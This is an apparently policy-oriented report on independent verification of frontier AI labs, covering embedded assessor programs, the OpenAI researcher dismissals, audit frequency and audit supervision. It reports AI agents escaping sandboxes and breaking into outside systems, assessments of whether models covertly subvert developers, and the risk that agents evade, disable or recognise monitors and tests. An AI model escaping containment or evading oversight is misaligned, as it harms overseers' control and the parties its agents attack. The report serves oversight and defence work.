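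Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents, and notes that banks get larger, rotating teams. Six people can still find serious faults, as two did at OpenAI within three weeks, but they can vouch only for what they had time to examine, and METR would have to say which parts of the company it never reached. METR also lacks the legal authority of bank examiners, since it is there at Anthropic's invitation.

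### What OpenAI put in place

OpenAI announced its program on November 16. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents the program as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, has collected the terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

| Assessor | Subject | Extent | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, subject to redactions |
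| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run at first; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
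| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers embedded with OpenAI's own | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has the most detailed terms. It will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For this work, OpenAI will provide code, datasets, intermediate versions of models, and training results, including the models' available reasoning and their rewards. These records could support a conclusion about the first claim that Apollo could not reach by querying the models, however extensively.

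The access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or expose intellectual property. UA.News reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavorable. This promise is useful but hard to enforce, because an unfavorable document about a model will often also contain intellectual property, and Apollo cannot judge OpenAI's reason for withholding a document it has never seen.

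OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer therefore cannot report a problem to Apollo in confidence.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two days in August. If Apollo has the August logs, it can check them and publish the finding. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish the engineer's account. Requiring corroboration is defensible because an offhand remark may be wrong, but OpenAI controls both the attestation and most of the records that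 could replace it.

Apollo's publication rights are still better than those in the summer pilot. There, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not disclose the redactions. Apollo, by contrast, can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It will also list the questions it could not assess.

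### Whether this is employee-level access

Critics say OpenAI has not given the access that Altman promised. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx, and only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI's outlines for Apollo and Transluce both mention researchers who can provide context. According to Mother Jones, METR proposed in October that investigators of unreleased models should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR is "less expansive" than the proposal.

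Mowshowitz welcomes the program and calls the partners credible, but he considers the pledge broken. He notes that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though Amodei had named such checks as a purpose of embedding evaluators at Anthropic. The omission matters most for the repairs OpenAI has announced since July, because Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire could all finish their work without learning whether those repairs are in place. METR's broader review of monitoring might cover some of the repairs, if METR and OpenAI agree on its scope.

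OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can use an existing process to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its key safety claims.

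Ahmad's defense has some force, because six specialists with four precise claims and the training records to test them may learn more about subversion than a team free to look anywhere in the company. But it does not resolve the complaint about the pledge, because employees can read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking permission. The lack of standards is also only a partial excuse. METR had contributed a year earlier to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The evaluators' letter had also set out minimum conditions two months before OpenAI announced its program.

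### The dismissed researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident. The dispute over the dismissals is partly about what employees may tell outside assessors.

OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers of leaking information about the design of its models to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with that person. OpenAI fired all three a week later. It said in an October 9 statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three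 safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said that its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers dispute this and say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had supposedly mishandled. Korbak says the company told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job," according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denies leaking intellectual property. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI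 risks*. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three had warned inside the company about new model designs that could be more capable but harder to understand or control.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Someone hiding a leak would probably use disappearing messages, but many people who work on sensitive subjects use them routinely. OpenAI has not said what information left the company, and it could hardly give details if the information was really secret. But it could let a trusted outsider examine the evidence and report whether it supports the charge.

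Whoever is right, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs over contact with METR will be more careful about what they tell the next assessor. A written rule on what they may share would help both sides. Anthropic's rule is that staff should share information with METR except in listed categories. OpenAI says it remains committed to embedding assessors, but the three researchers think its November terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. Korbak called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

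### Why developers keep secrets

Keeping some information secret protects the public. A thief who stole a model's weights could run it without any safeguards, and anyone who read a full account of an unpatched flaw could exploit it. Publishing the prompts that get a model to help with a biological weapon could do even more harm.

Every assessor that holds a developer's secrets also gives attackers another way to get them, even if the assessor takes precautions. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR restricts most of its services to approved devices and lets researchers view only the transcripts they are authorized to see.

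Trade secrets are harder to judge because keeping them may not benefit the public. The companies fear that embedded assessors will carry what they learn to rivals. According to Reuters, they have discussed having employees watch the assessors and barring them from working at two labs at the same time. Being watched could discourage employees from speaking frankly to assessors. Barring assessors from working at two labs would further limit their availability in a field with few qualified people.

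Information that is valuable to a competitor can also be essential for judging risk, and model architecture is the clearest example. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words, which monitors read to catch misbehavior. The dismissed researchers worried about designs that would make this harder. Apollo's fourth claim, that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion, also depends partly on the architecture. Anthropic gives METR broad access but excludes architecture, so METR might not be able to tell whether a new design had made Anthropic's monitoring less reliable.

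Assessors also have information to keep private, especially their test questions, because a developer that saw them could train its model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes such conflicts, in which one party needs information that the other wants to keep private. Each side may also need assurance about what it can't inspect, such as whether the test questions have stayed private.

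### Showing more without publishing everything

Companies considering a merger can share secrets with a "clean team" of a few outsiders, who study the sensitive material and stay out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A developer could let two METR researchers examine its model's architecture in the same way. They would work on the developer's premises and publish only their answer to an agreed question, such as whether the model can pass information between reasoning steps in a form that monitors cannot read.

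Software can let an evaluator test a model without the developer revealing the model or the evaluator revealing its questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, that does this by running evaluations inside a sealed area of a computer chip. Brundage and colleagues note that the tests so far have involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

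When a developer withholds material, a short public note can prevent much of the harm. Suppose an assessor asks for the transcripts of 310 sandbox tests and receives 300, none of which contains an escape. If the developer withheld ten at random, the assessor can still be 95% confident that the escape rate is below about 1%. If the developer chose which ten to withhold, all ten could contain escapes, for a rate of 3.2% in the full set. A reader can work this out from a note that gives the number of missing transcripts and the reason for withholding them. Without the note, the reader would assume that the assessor had seen everything.

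Under the summer pilot's terms, METR and Redwood could not have published such a note about OpenAI's redactions. Under the newer terms at both companies, METR and Apollo can describe the effects of a redaction. But the public terms do not name an outsider who could settle a dispute. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation, with decisions quick enough that disputes over access do not delay the audit. They also want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite accounting standards, under which an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify its opinion or decline to give one. Doing so is milder than drawing an adverse inference and fairer to a developer with a real security concern, but the developer still does not get a clean report.

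A confidential report to a regulator would do more than a public note because the regulator could read the details of an unpatched flaw that the public should not see, and judge whether the developer had used "security" as an excuse to hide a mistake. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. California's November recommendations call for such reports, but the Illinois law does not require them. The regulator would have to protect the report as carefully as the developer does.

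Assessors who depend on a developer's invitation may be less frank in what they publish. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report on the Hugging Face incident, and the METR and Redwood reviewers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. The reviewers say nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually received. But they admitted, in Reuters and in their own writing, that they had weighed the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. A legal right of access, like the European Commission's, would remove that worry, because a developer could not respond to a harsh report by refusing access in the future.

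## How often to verify

Even an assessor with a legal right of access learns only about the period it examines. A developer can pass an audit in January, lose a safeguard to a careless update in February, and operate without it until the next check. The schedule of checks largely determines how long such a lapse can last.

### Four ways to schedule a check

The simplest schedule has dates set in advance, as with the annual audit in Illinois or Facebook's biennial assessments for the FTC. Both sides can budget for the audits, which take place even in years when nothing seems to have gone wrong. But the developer knows when the auditor is coming and can put extra engineers on the night shift that month. An auditor who examines only the current state of the systems will also miss most short lapses. If a sandbox leaks for two weeks, a yearly visit has about a 4% chance of falling within those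 weeks.

Reading logs from the whole year can reveal lapses that nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since the July breach. It has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times.

A check can instead follow an event, such as a new model, a large training run, an incident or a changed safeguard. Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes, according to the law firm Cooley. In Illinois, a developer must publish a report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model. It must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the developer writes these reports itself, and an outsider checks its compliance only in the annual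 audit.

Event triggers miss changes that nobody treats as events. The developer usually judges whether a change is large enough to require a new review, and Brundage and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how much more capable a model must become before it needs one. The escape of September 20 began with a configuration error, which might well have seemed too small to trigger a review.

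A safeguard can also turn out to be weak when the developer has changed nothing. While testing its defenses before the October restart, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code. Brotli's source code had included a fix for the root cause since February, but its maintainers had not released a new version because nobody yet knew the flaw was a security problem. Systems running the released version stayed exposed for months, with no event to prompt a check.

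Incidents at other companies are also useful triggers for verification. Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own models only when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. A regulator could require every frontier developer to search its records after a serious incident at any of them.

Random visits give the developer no time to prepare. But a verifier who picks a system at random may spend the day on a harmless one. Random timing can also leave a long gap between visits.

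Continuous monitoring, in which software checks settings and activity at all times, is the only schedule likely to catch a lapse within hours. But a monitor detects only problems its designers anticipated, and someone has to act on its alerts, which OpenAI's staff failed to do on June 27. The monitor also needs checking, because AI agents may learn to evade it or switch it off. Software cannot be used to verify whether the head of safety has the power in practice to stop a training run.

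Brundage and colleagues propose combining several of these schedules, depending on how fast the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor settings and model behavior automatically. Under the proposal, findings would also lapse when conditions change. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organization must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the approval's requirements.

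### How long a lapse goes unseen

If audits take place every *T* months and a lapse is equally likely to begin at any point between two of them, the next audit is on average *T*/2 months away when the lapse begins.

Suppose also that each audit catches the lapse with probability *d*. If an audit misses it, the lapse continues for another *T* months, until the next one. The average number of audits needed to catch it is 1/*d*, so the average number of misses is 1/*d* − 1. The mean delay is therefore

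*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

| Time between audits | Mean delay if each audit catches half of lapses (*d* = 0.5) | Mean delay if each audit catches 90% (*d* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 18 months | 7.3 months |
| Three months | 4.5 months | 1.8 months |
| One month | 1.5 months | 0.6 months |

With yearly audits and *d* = 0.5, one lapse in eight is still undetected after three audits, by which time it is more than two years old. If assessments took place every two years, as Facebook's do, the mean delay before detection at the same *d* would be three years.

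Doubling the number of audits halves the average delay, so two audits a year at *d* = 0.5 would reduce it from 18 months to nine. One yearly audit at *d* = 0.9 does slightly better, but no yearly audit, however thorough, can bring the average below six months.

Having an inspector on site every day doesn't guarantee that problems are found quickly. If the inspector has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of recognizing a problem, recognizing it will take about 1,000 days on average. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, inspectors saw signs of corrosion for years without understanding them.

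The formula assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the lapse, which may be too optimistic. Suppose an auditor's method always catches half of the possible lapses and never catches the others. The average *d* is still 0.5, but half of the lapses will last until something else exposes them. Changing the method or the auditor would then help more than auditing more often.

The calculation also supports surprise visits. If the auditor comes on a random day each calendar year, the gaps between visits become uneven. A lapse is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one, so this adds at most one month to the mean delay. But if surprise raises *d* from 0.5 to 0.9, the mean delay still falls from 18 months to about eight.

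### Models change faster than auditors return

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of what language models can do. GPT-4 led that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. At this pace, the lead would change about 11 times during the 18 months that a lapse could go undetected under a weak annual audit.

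The index counts any gain as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and covers all developers together. But individual companies have also released models quickly. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and followed it with GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 by late April 2026, about one every nine weeks, excluding smaller and specialized models. Anthropic released its Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 at about the same rate. At that rate, an auditor who tested only a company's current flagship once a year would test about one flagship in six.

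An audit at the second AI Assurance Level takes months, so a new model may replace the one under review before the auditor has finished. Long audits are therefore better suited to reviewing the company, its sandboxes and its alarm systems. For a new model, the verifier needs a short check that starts when the model is introduced.

That check should come before the model first works in the sandbox, not before its public release. Checks triggered by product launches would have missed the experimental models behind the Hugging Face breach. Testing every internal version of a model would be impractical because developers produce so many. A crude rule agreed in advance, such as requiring a check whenever a model's score on a standard hacking test rises by a set number of points, would be better than letting the developer judge each case.

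### When Gujarat doubled its inspections

Frequent checks can still achieve little. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested more frequent government inspections in Gujarat, where they had also run their experiment on private auditors. The state's pollution regulator had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required, so it used its judgment about where to send them.

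J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by a research network that specializes in randomized trials, describes the design. Researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants in three districts to receive extra inspections and left the other 479 under the usual system. The extra resources guaranteed each plant in the first group a visit in the first quarter of the year and gave it a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The regulator's own engineers and scientists made the visits but could not choose which plants in the group got the added visits.

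The inspection rate more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. The researchers' 2014 working paper reported no significant fall in average emissions. The regulator cited the group that received extra inspections for violations more than twice as often as the others, but was no more likely to catch extreme polluters in that group or to impose costly penalties on it.

The researchers think poor targeting explains the weak result. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. The researchers estimate that it inspected half of all plants less than once a year but might visit the worst ones ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, and the regulator reserved severe punishment mainly for them. In simulations based on the experiment, visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number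 of random ones. The regulator chose those visits with poor information about what plants were emitting, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce pollution further.

American workplace inspections seem to offer similar gains. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a 2017 conference paper, used machine learning to estimate where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. It concluded that the federal workplace safety agency could avert 66% more injuries at the sites it inspected, at no extra cost. This result also comes from a simulation, and it is unknown how well it would hold up if employers learned what made the agency likely to visit.

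Penalties also matter. In *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, Hanna and Oliva (2010) caution that inspections with no financial consequences may or may not reduce pollution. They cite research on school programs that combined monitoring with incentives, in which the incentives produced much of the effect.

Random inspections reduced workplace injuries in California, but inspectors there could impose fines, and the study compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones. The Gujarat study instead measured the effect of adding visits to existing ones. A developer's first outside check may likewise be worth much more than its fourth, and quarterly audits that the developer is free to ignore might find more problems without leading to more fixes.

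There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a verifier gains little by choosing which company to visit. It can choose which systems to examine within each company, starting with the sandboxes that hold the most capable agents and any repair that has already failed once. It should also pick some systems at random, because if it looks only where it expects trouble, it won't discover when its expectations are wrong. Random selection also makes it harder for an inspector who is friendly to the company to avoid an awkward subject.

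### An example schedule for one repair

The schedule below is an illustration, not taken from any law or agreement. It covers a serious fix, repairing a sandbox that agents have escaped.

| When | What the verifier does | What would reopen the item |
|---|---|---|
| Before training restarts | Compares the settings on every machine with the approved plan, and has agents as capable as those in training try to get out by any route | An escape, or a machine with the wrong settings |
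| Two weeks after the restart | Reads all network logs and alerts since the restart, and compares the settings again | Traffic that nobody can explain, or a serious alert that staff ignored |
| Before a markedly more capable model enters the sandbox, or when the barrier changes | Repeats the escape tests with the newest model and some new scenarios | An escape by a route that earlier models did not find |
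| Once a year, on a date the developer does not know | Samples logs and alerts from the whole year, interviews staff, and confirms that the other checks took place | A skipped check, or the same fault in another sandbox |

OpenAI did much of the work listed in the first row before it resumed training on October 1, though it relied on its own tests. The Tribune reports that OpenAI also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

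The early recheck is needed because hurried repairs can fail quickly. OpenAI's July repair failed within two days, and its next known lapse came 23 days after the August restart. A recheck at two weeks would have been too late for the first failure, so automated monitors have to run from the first hour. The two-week recheck would have caught the September configuration error only if the error was already present.

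If a new flagship model arrives every nine weeks, the third row adds about six checks a year. If each check or audit has an even chance of catching a lapse, the mean delay before detection is about three months, compared with 18 months for a yearly audit alone. These checks can be short because they test one barrier instead of the whole company. After two years with no lapses found, the verifier might move the item into the general annual audit, but it should keep the check for new models, since a more capable agent may get past a barrier that hasn't changed.

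### What frequent checks cost

An American air pollution inspection costs an average of $2,000 to $5,000, according to Hanna and Oliva, and regulators carried out about 20,000 a year between 1985 and 2001. The cheapest AI audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimates costs at least 60 times as much. Audits also take up the developer's staff time, because the engineers who explain the sandbox to the auditor are often the ones who would otherwise be fixing it. Auditing five developers monthly would require 60 audits a year, and the field has few qualified auditors.

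The auditors would probably respond by doing less in each audit. If monthly audits were so rushed that each had only a 10% chance of catching a lapse, the mean delay would be 9.5 months, longer than with one yearly audit at *d* = 0.9. A verifier that reacts to every small change will have the same problem, and Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against this.

Frequent visits help an auditor learn the company's systems and do better work, but the auditor may also come to share the staff's view of what is normal. The NRC rotates its resident inspectors for this reason. Frequent audits also make a private auditor more dependent on the client's fees. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditing firm's annual fees, though they doubt that these thresholds suit a market with so few clients. If a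 firm audited one client four times a year at $300,000 per audit, it would earn $1.2 million from that client and need more than $8 million in total fees to stay below 15%.

Each test also helps the developer predict the next one. After six escape tests in a year, engineers can guess what the seventh will look like, and a model trained on records of the earlier tests might learn to recognize it. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping tests out of the developer's sight by running them in secure environments like those that regulators operate for car emissions. The verifier would still have to keep writing new scenarios, which takes time from the people best qualified to run the tests.

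Preparing for an audit can improve safety, for example when it prompts a developer to close a hole in its sandbox. The harm comes when the developer relaxes its controls after the auditor leaves. An unannounced check of the settings a few weeks later would show whether this had happened.

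## Who supervises the auditors, and what a failed audit leads to

An auditor can arrive on schedule and still do poor work. The developer has little reason to complain about a lenient audit, and the public usually sees only a summary and a redacted report, so someone else has to check the auditor. When a good audit finds that a developer has not fixed a problem, someone with legal power has to act on it.

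### Tools for supervising an auditor

Supervision can start before the first audit, with accreditation. An accreditation body reviews an auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest, and often sends someone to watch it work. This keeps out incompetent firms, but a firm that is careful while the assessor is watching may be less careful later.

A supervisor can also inspect the files of finished audits, which hold the auditor's tests, samples and reasoning. From these, the supervisor can judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its conclusion, but not whether the evidence is real. The auditors in Gujarat who invented pollution readings could have kept their files in good order. Backchecks can expose invented results, as they did in Gujarat, but they cost more than inspecting files. If the work is bad, the supervisor can demand corrections, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke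 the auditor's license.

California will use few of these tools. Under the registry law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency will publish what auditors tell it about themselves, with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The agency may investigate when someone reports a violation, and can then remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, it must give them a chance to correct the violation or contest the decision. Licensed accountants answer to the state's Board of Accountancy instead. IVOs can also lose their designation, but auditors do not need that designation to work.

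The law does not provide for routine inspection of audit files, so a lenient audit may be discovered only if someone complains. The people who know most about it work for the auditor or the developer, though the law protects the auditor's employees if they report violations. Even this light supervision costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

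Illinois has no supervisor for its auditors. The law, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, assigns no official to review their working papers.

### How the accounting board inspects audit firms

The most developed model for supervising auditors is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, because auditors had policed themselves poorly. It is a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fees on public companies and brokers pay for it, so it does not depend on the audit firms for funding.

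Every firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the rest at least every three years. They choose some of the firm's audits, mostly risky ones, and concentrate on the parts where mistakes are likely. They read the working papers, question the audit team and put their objections in writing. The firm can dispute a draft report with the board, then ask the SEC to review the final version before it is published.

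Part I.A of the report contains the most serious findings about individual audits, which are that the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. An AI auditor would receive such a finding if it declared a sandbox secure after checking the settings on only six of its 40 machines, even if the sandbox was secure. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, says that a deficiency does not necessarily mean a company's accounts were wrong, and that the inspected audits may not be representative of a firm's work.

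The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) and Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms*.

| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest firms | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% |
| All inspected firms | 29% | 34% | 40% | 46% | 39% |

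After two decades of inspections, about four in ten inspected audits still had a serious gap in the evidence. In 2025 the rate for the four largest firms dropped to 8%. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) reports rates of 5% for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, but 33% and 34% for Grant Thornton and BDO, the next two firms. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they inspected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

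George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the big firms improved so much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he notes that Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year. With 64 audits inspected, a fall that large would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. Over the same period, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The board's new chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after firms objected, though he admits this is speculation about a confidential process.

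His calculation makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the result could still reflect better audits, more lenient inspectors or an easier selection of audits. A supervisor of AI auditors could make its figures easier to interpret by reviewing a random sample of audits each year with the same method. It could also repeat some of the auditors' tests, since a lenient supervisor can more easily drop an objection to an audit file than explain away an escape that its own testers found.

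The choice of which audits to inspect also has to stay secret. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees who helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to review. Its staff used the lists to revise working papers before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019.

### The 12-month rule

PCAOB inspectors also examine how a firm trains, supervises and rewards its auditors. By law, criticisms of this quality-control system stay private if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. Otherwise, the board publishes them.

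The rule gives a firm a reason to fix problems quickly, and perhaps to be more candid with inspectors. But clients and investors may rely on the firm's opinions for much longer than a year without knowing about the weakness. The board criticized Deloitte's quality controls in a May 2008 report, decided that the firm had not done enough to fix them, and published the criticisms in October 2011.

A firm may still not have fixed the problem even if the board publishes nothing after 12 months. The board has said that it looks for substantial good-faith progress, and that a favorable decision does not mean the firm has completely cured the defect. Bank examiners at the OCC would probably keep a partly fixed defect open.

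Twelve months would be too long for an AI auditor, whose client might release five or six flagship models in that time. A deadline of two or three months would be more useful, and the regulator and the boards of the auditor's clients should be informed at once. Only the auditor's internal weaknesses should be kept private. If an inspector learned that an auditor had wrongly cleared a leaking sandbox, outsiders whom the AI agents inside it could attack would need a warning long before the deadline.

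### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft but has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing selected and paid about 1,500 such employees around the time it developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

These employees compared designs and test results with the FAA's safety rules. One of the new features was MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated it was pointing up too sharply. In 2016 Boeing expanded MCAS to work at low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The safety assessment that Boeing gave the FAA did not fully reflect the change. A developer would do something similar if it gave its agents new permissions after an auditor had approved their sandbox.

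MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. A congressional investigation found that at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but none told the agency. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

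By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. An international team of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that this much delegation was not unsafe in itself, but the FAA understood too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing was checking it properly. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing representatives who responded also said they perceived undue pressure.

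Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and give them advisers from its own staff. Before it delegates work on critical features, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also prohibits managers from interfering with these employees, but an expert panel found in 2024 that Boeing's arrangements still left room for retaliation against them.

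The FAA had also taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019. It returned some of this work to Boeing in September 2025, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the agency compare Boeing's checks with its own, and an AI regulator could use a similar arrangement to decide how far to trust a new auditor.

### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. European law let a manufacturer choose a private "notified body" to certify its quality system before selling such a product. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company.

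TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's procedures and design documents. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records, which could have shown what PIP was buying. For years, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that employees hid the evidence before the auditors came.

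French surgeons were reporting an unusual number of ruptured implants by 2008, but the French regulator did not inspect the factory until March 2010, when it found the industrial silicone and stopped sales. The German authorities responsible for supervising TÜV Rheinland had not caught the weakness in its audits, though the audits arguably fell little short of what the rules then required. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, unless they had evidence that a device might not comply.

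The EU now requires notified bodies to visit each device manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of its products. Teams that include experts from the European Commission and other countries help assess the notified bodies, so a lenient national regulator is no longer their only supervisor.

An auditor conducting an AI developer's yearly audit under the Illinois law could repeat TÜV Rheinland's mistake. If the auditor announced its visit and read only the sandbox policy and settings that the developer supplied, it could certify a sandbox that the developer did not use. Records from the computing cluster would serve the same purpose as PIP's purchase records, because they show which machines the agents ran on.

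### Whether victims can sue the auditor

A lawsuit can punish an auditor when its supervisor has failed to act. In 2021 a Paris appeals court held TÜV Rheinland negligent and responsible for compensating women with PIP implants. The company said it was also a victim of PIP's fraud. German courts had rejected a patient's claim against it in 2017, so women with the same implant had different rights in different countries.

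American courts have been cautious about letting outsiders sue auditors. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992) that generally only the client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence, not investors who lose money. People whom the auditor specifically meant to influence may still have a claim if its report was careless and misleading. Courts are more open to claims over physical injuries. If AI agents escaped from a sandbox that an auditor had approved, a company that lost money in the attack would probably have a harder case than a patient hurt when a hospital's systems failed. No American court has yet applied these rules to an AI auditor.

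The new AI laws do not fill the gap. Illinois's penalties apply to developers, not auditors. The EU can fine notified bodies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, but these bodies certify high-risk AI products and do not audit frontier models.

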